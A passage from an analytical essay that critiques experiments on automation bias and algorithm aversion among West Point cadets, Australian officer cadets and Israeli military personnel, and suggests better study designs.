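On this version of the curve, the cadets are almost exactly at the peak, where people rely on AI the most. The two studies weight the parts of the score differently, but the original weights only lower the cadets' average to about .39. The theory may still be right, but it does not clearly predict that these cadets would be less prone to automation bias than the public.

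The shape of the curve could also explain why the cadet study found no effect of background. The published regression includes only a linear term for background, and a straight line fitted to a curve that rises and falls can look flat.

#### Three years and nine countries

The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In between, chatbots became common, and many students saw them produce made-up facts and citations. Any group of 22-year-olds might have become warier of AI in those years, even if they didn't attend West Point.

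Kahn and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, so people's ability to do it should not have changed. That seems right, but the worry is about how people treat the adviser. The second is that the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much, especially outside the United States. That might be true, but the comparison group is university-educated people aged 25 or younger. The researchers chose that age limit because openness to technology, particularly AI, varies so much with age, and young adults have been among the keenest users of chatbots.

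Their third reply is that the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training, which the age of the public data does not affect. This assumes that training made the difference, but the comparison cannot show whether the cause was training or the passing of three years. Elsewhere in the article, the researchers accept that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 "undoubtedly" explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background.

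The comparison group also came from nine countries. The regression table lists no adjustment for nationality, though Horowitz and Kahn made one in the original study. If each country supplied a similar share of the group's 702 people, only about 80 were American. Cadets might differ from young people in Japan or Russia because they are American rather than because they are cadets.

A new survey of American university students would deal with both problems cheaply. If students in 2025 or 2026 followed wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did, West Point would explain little of the cadets' result. The researchers could also give the task to new cadets in their first week and to cadets about to graduate. A large difference between them would suggest that something at the academy affects how cadets respond to advice, although the researchers would have to rule out the effects of four years of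 growing up and of weaker cadets leaving.

There are still good reasons to think that training could help. Kahn argues in her 2025 essay that militaries have unusual control over the people who use their machines, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective," which is a fair description of the evidence, though he added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now."

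Kahn and colleagues also recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, officers in other services, and officers in mid or late career. The war-college students in Lushenko's surveys would be an obvious choice. Nobody has yet measured whether the officers who gave autonomous weapons low trust ratings also reject good advice from software.

### Cadets and soldiers in other countries

Australian researchers ran a similar test on 81 officer cadets in August and September 2024 (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet operated a simulated remote gun that protected a patrol. The cadets watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a camera or phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition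 software, and some of the labels were wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly affected whether the cadets made the right decision. What the stranger was carrying did affect their decisions in most versions of the test. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on what they saw, perhaps because the instructions had warned them that the labels might be wrong. An experiment with 81 people could have missed a modest effect, but the result resembles the one from West Point, where cadets could also see the evidence for themselves and mostly stayed with their own judgment.

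The warning may be the more useful lesson, since it takes almost no effort to give. But it seems to have led the Australian cadets to ignore good labels along with bad ones, so it did not teach them which labels to trust.

The largest military experiment points more strongly toward algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare* reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no evidence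 of automation bias.

Unlike the West Point experiment, this design defines aversion by comparing a machine with a person, so general reluctance to approve strikes can't be mistaken for distrust of AI. But its questions have no right or wrong answers, as the cadets' did. An officer who prefers intelligence from a person is making a mistake only if the machine is at least as accurate. An officer who approves nearly every strike, whatever the source, would show no automation bias by this measure.

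Higher stakes may explain why the Israelis, unlike the cadets, treated machines and people differently. The Israelis were deciding whether to approve an attack that might kill civilians. The cadets only had to identify an aircraft, and nobody in the scenario died if they were wrong. Kahn and colleagues could test this explanation by telling half of their respondents that a missile battery will fire at any aircraft they call hostile, and that some of the aircraft might carry passengers.
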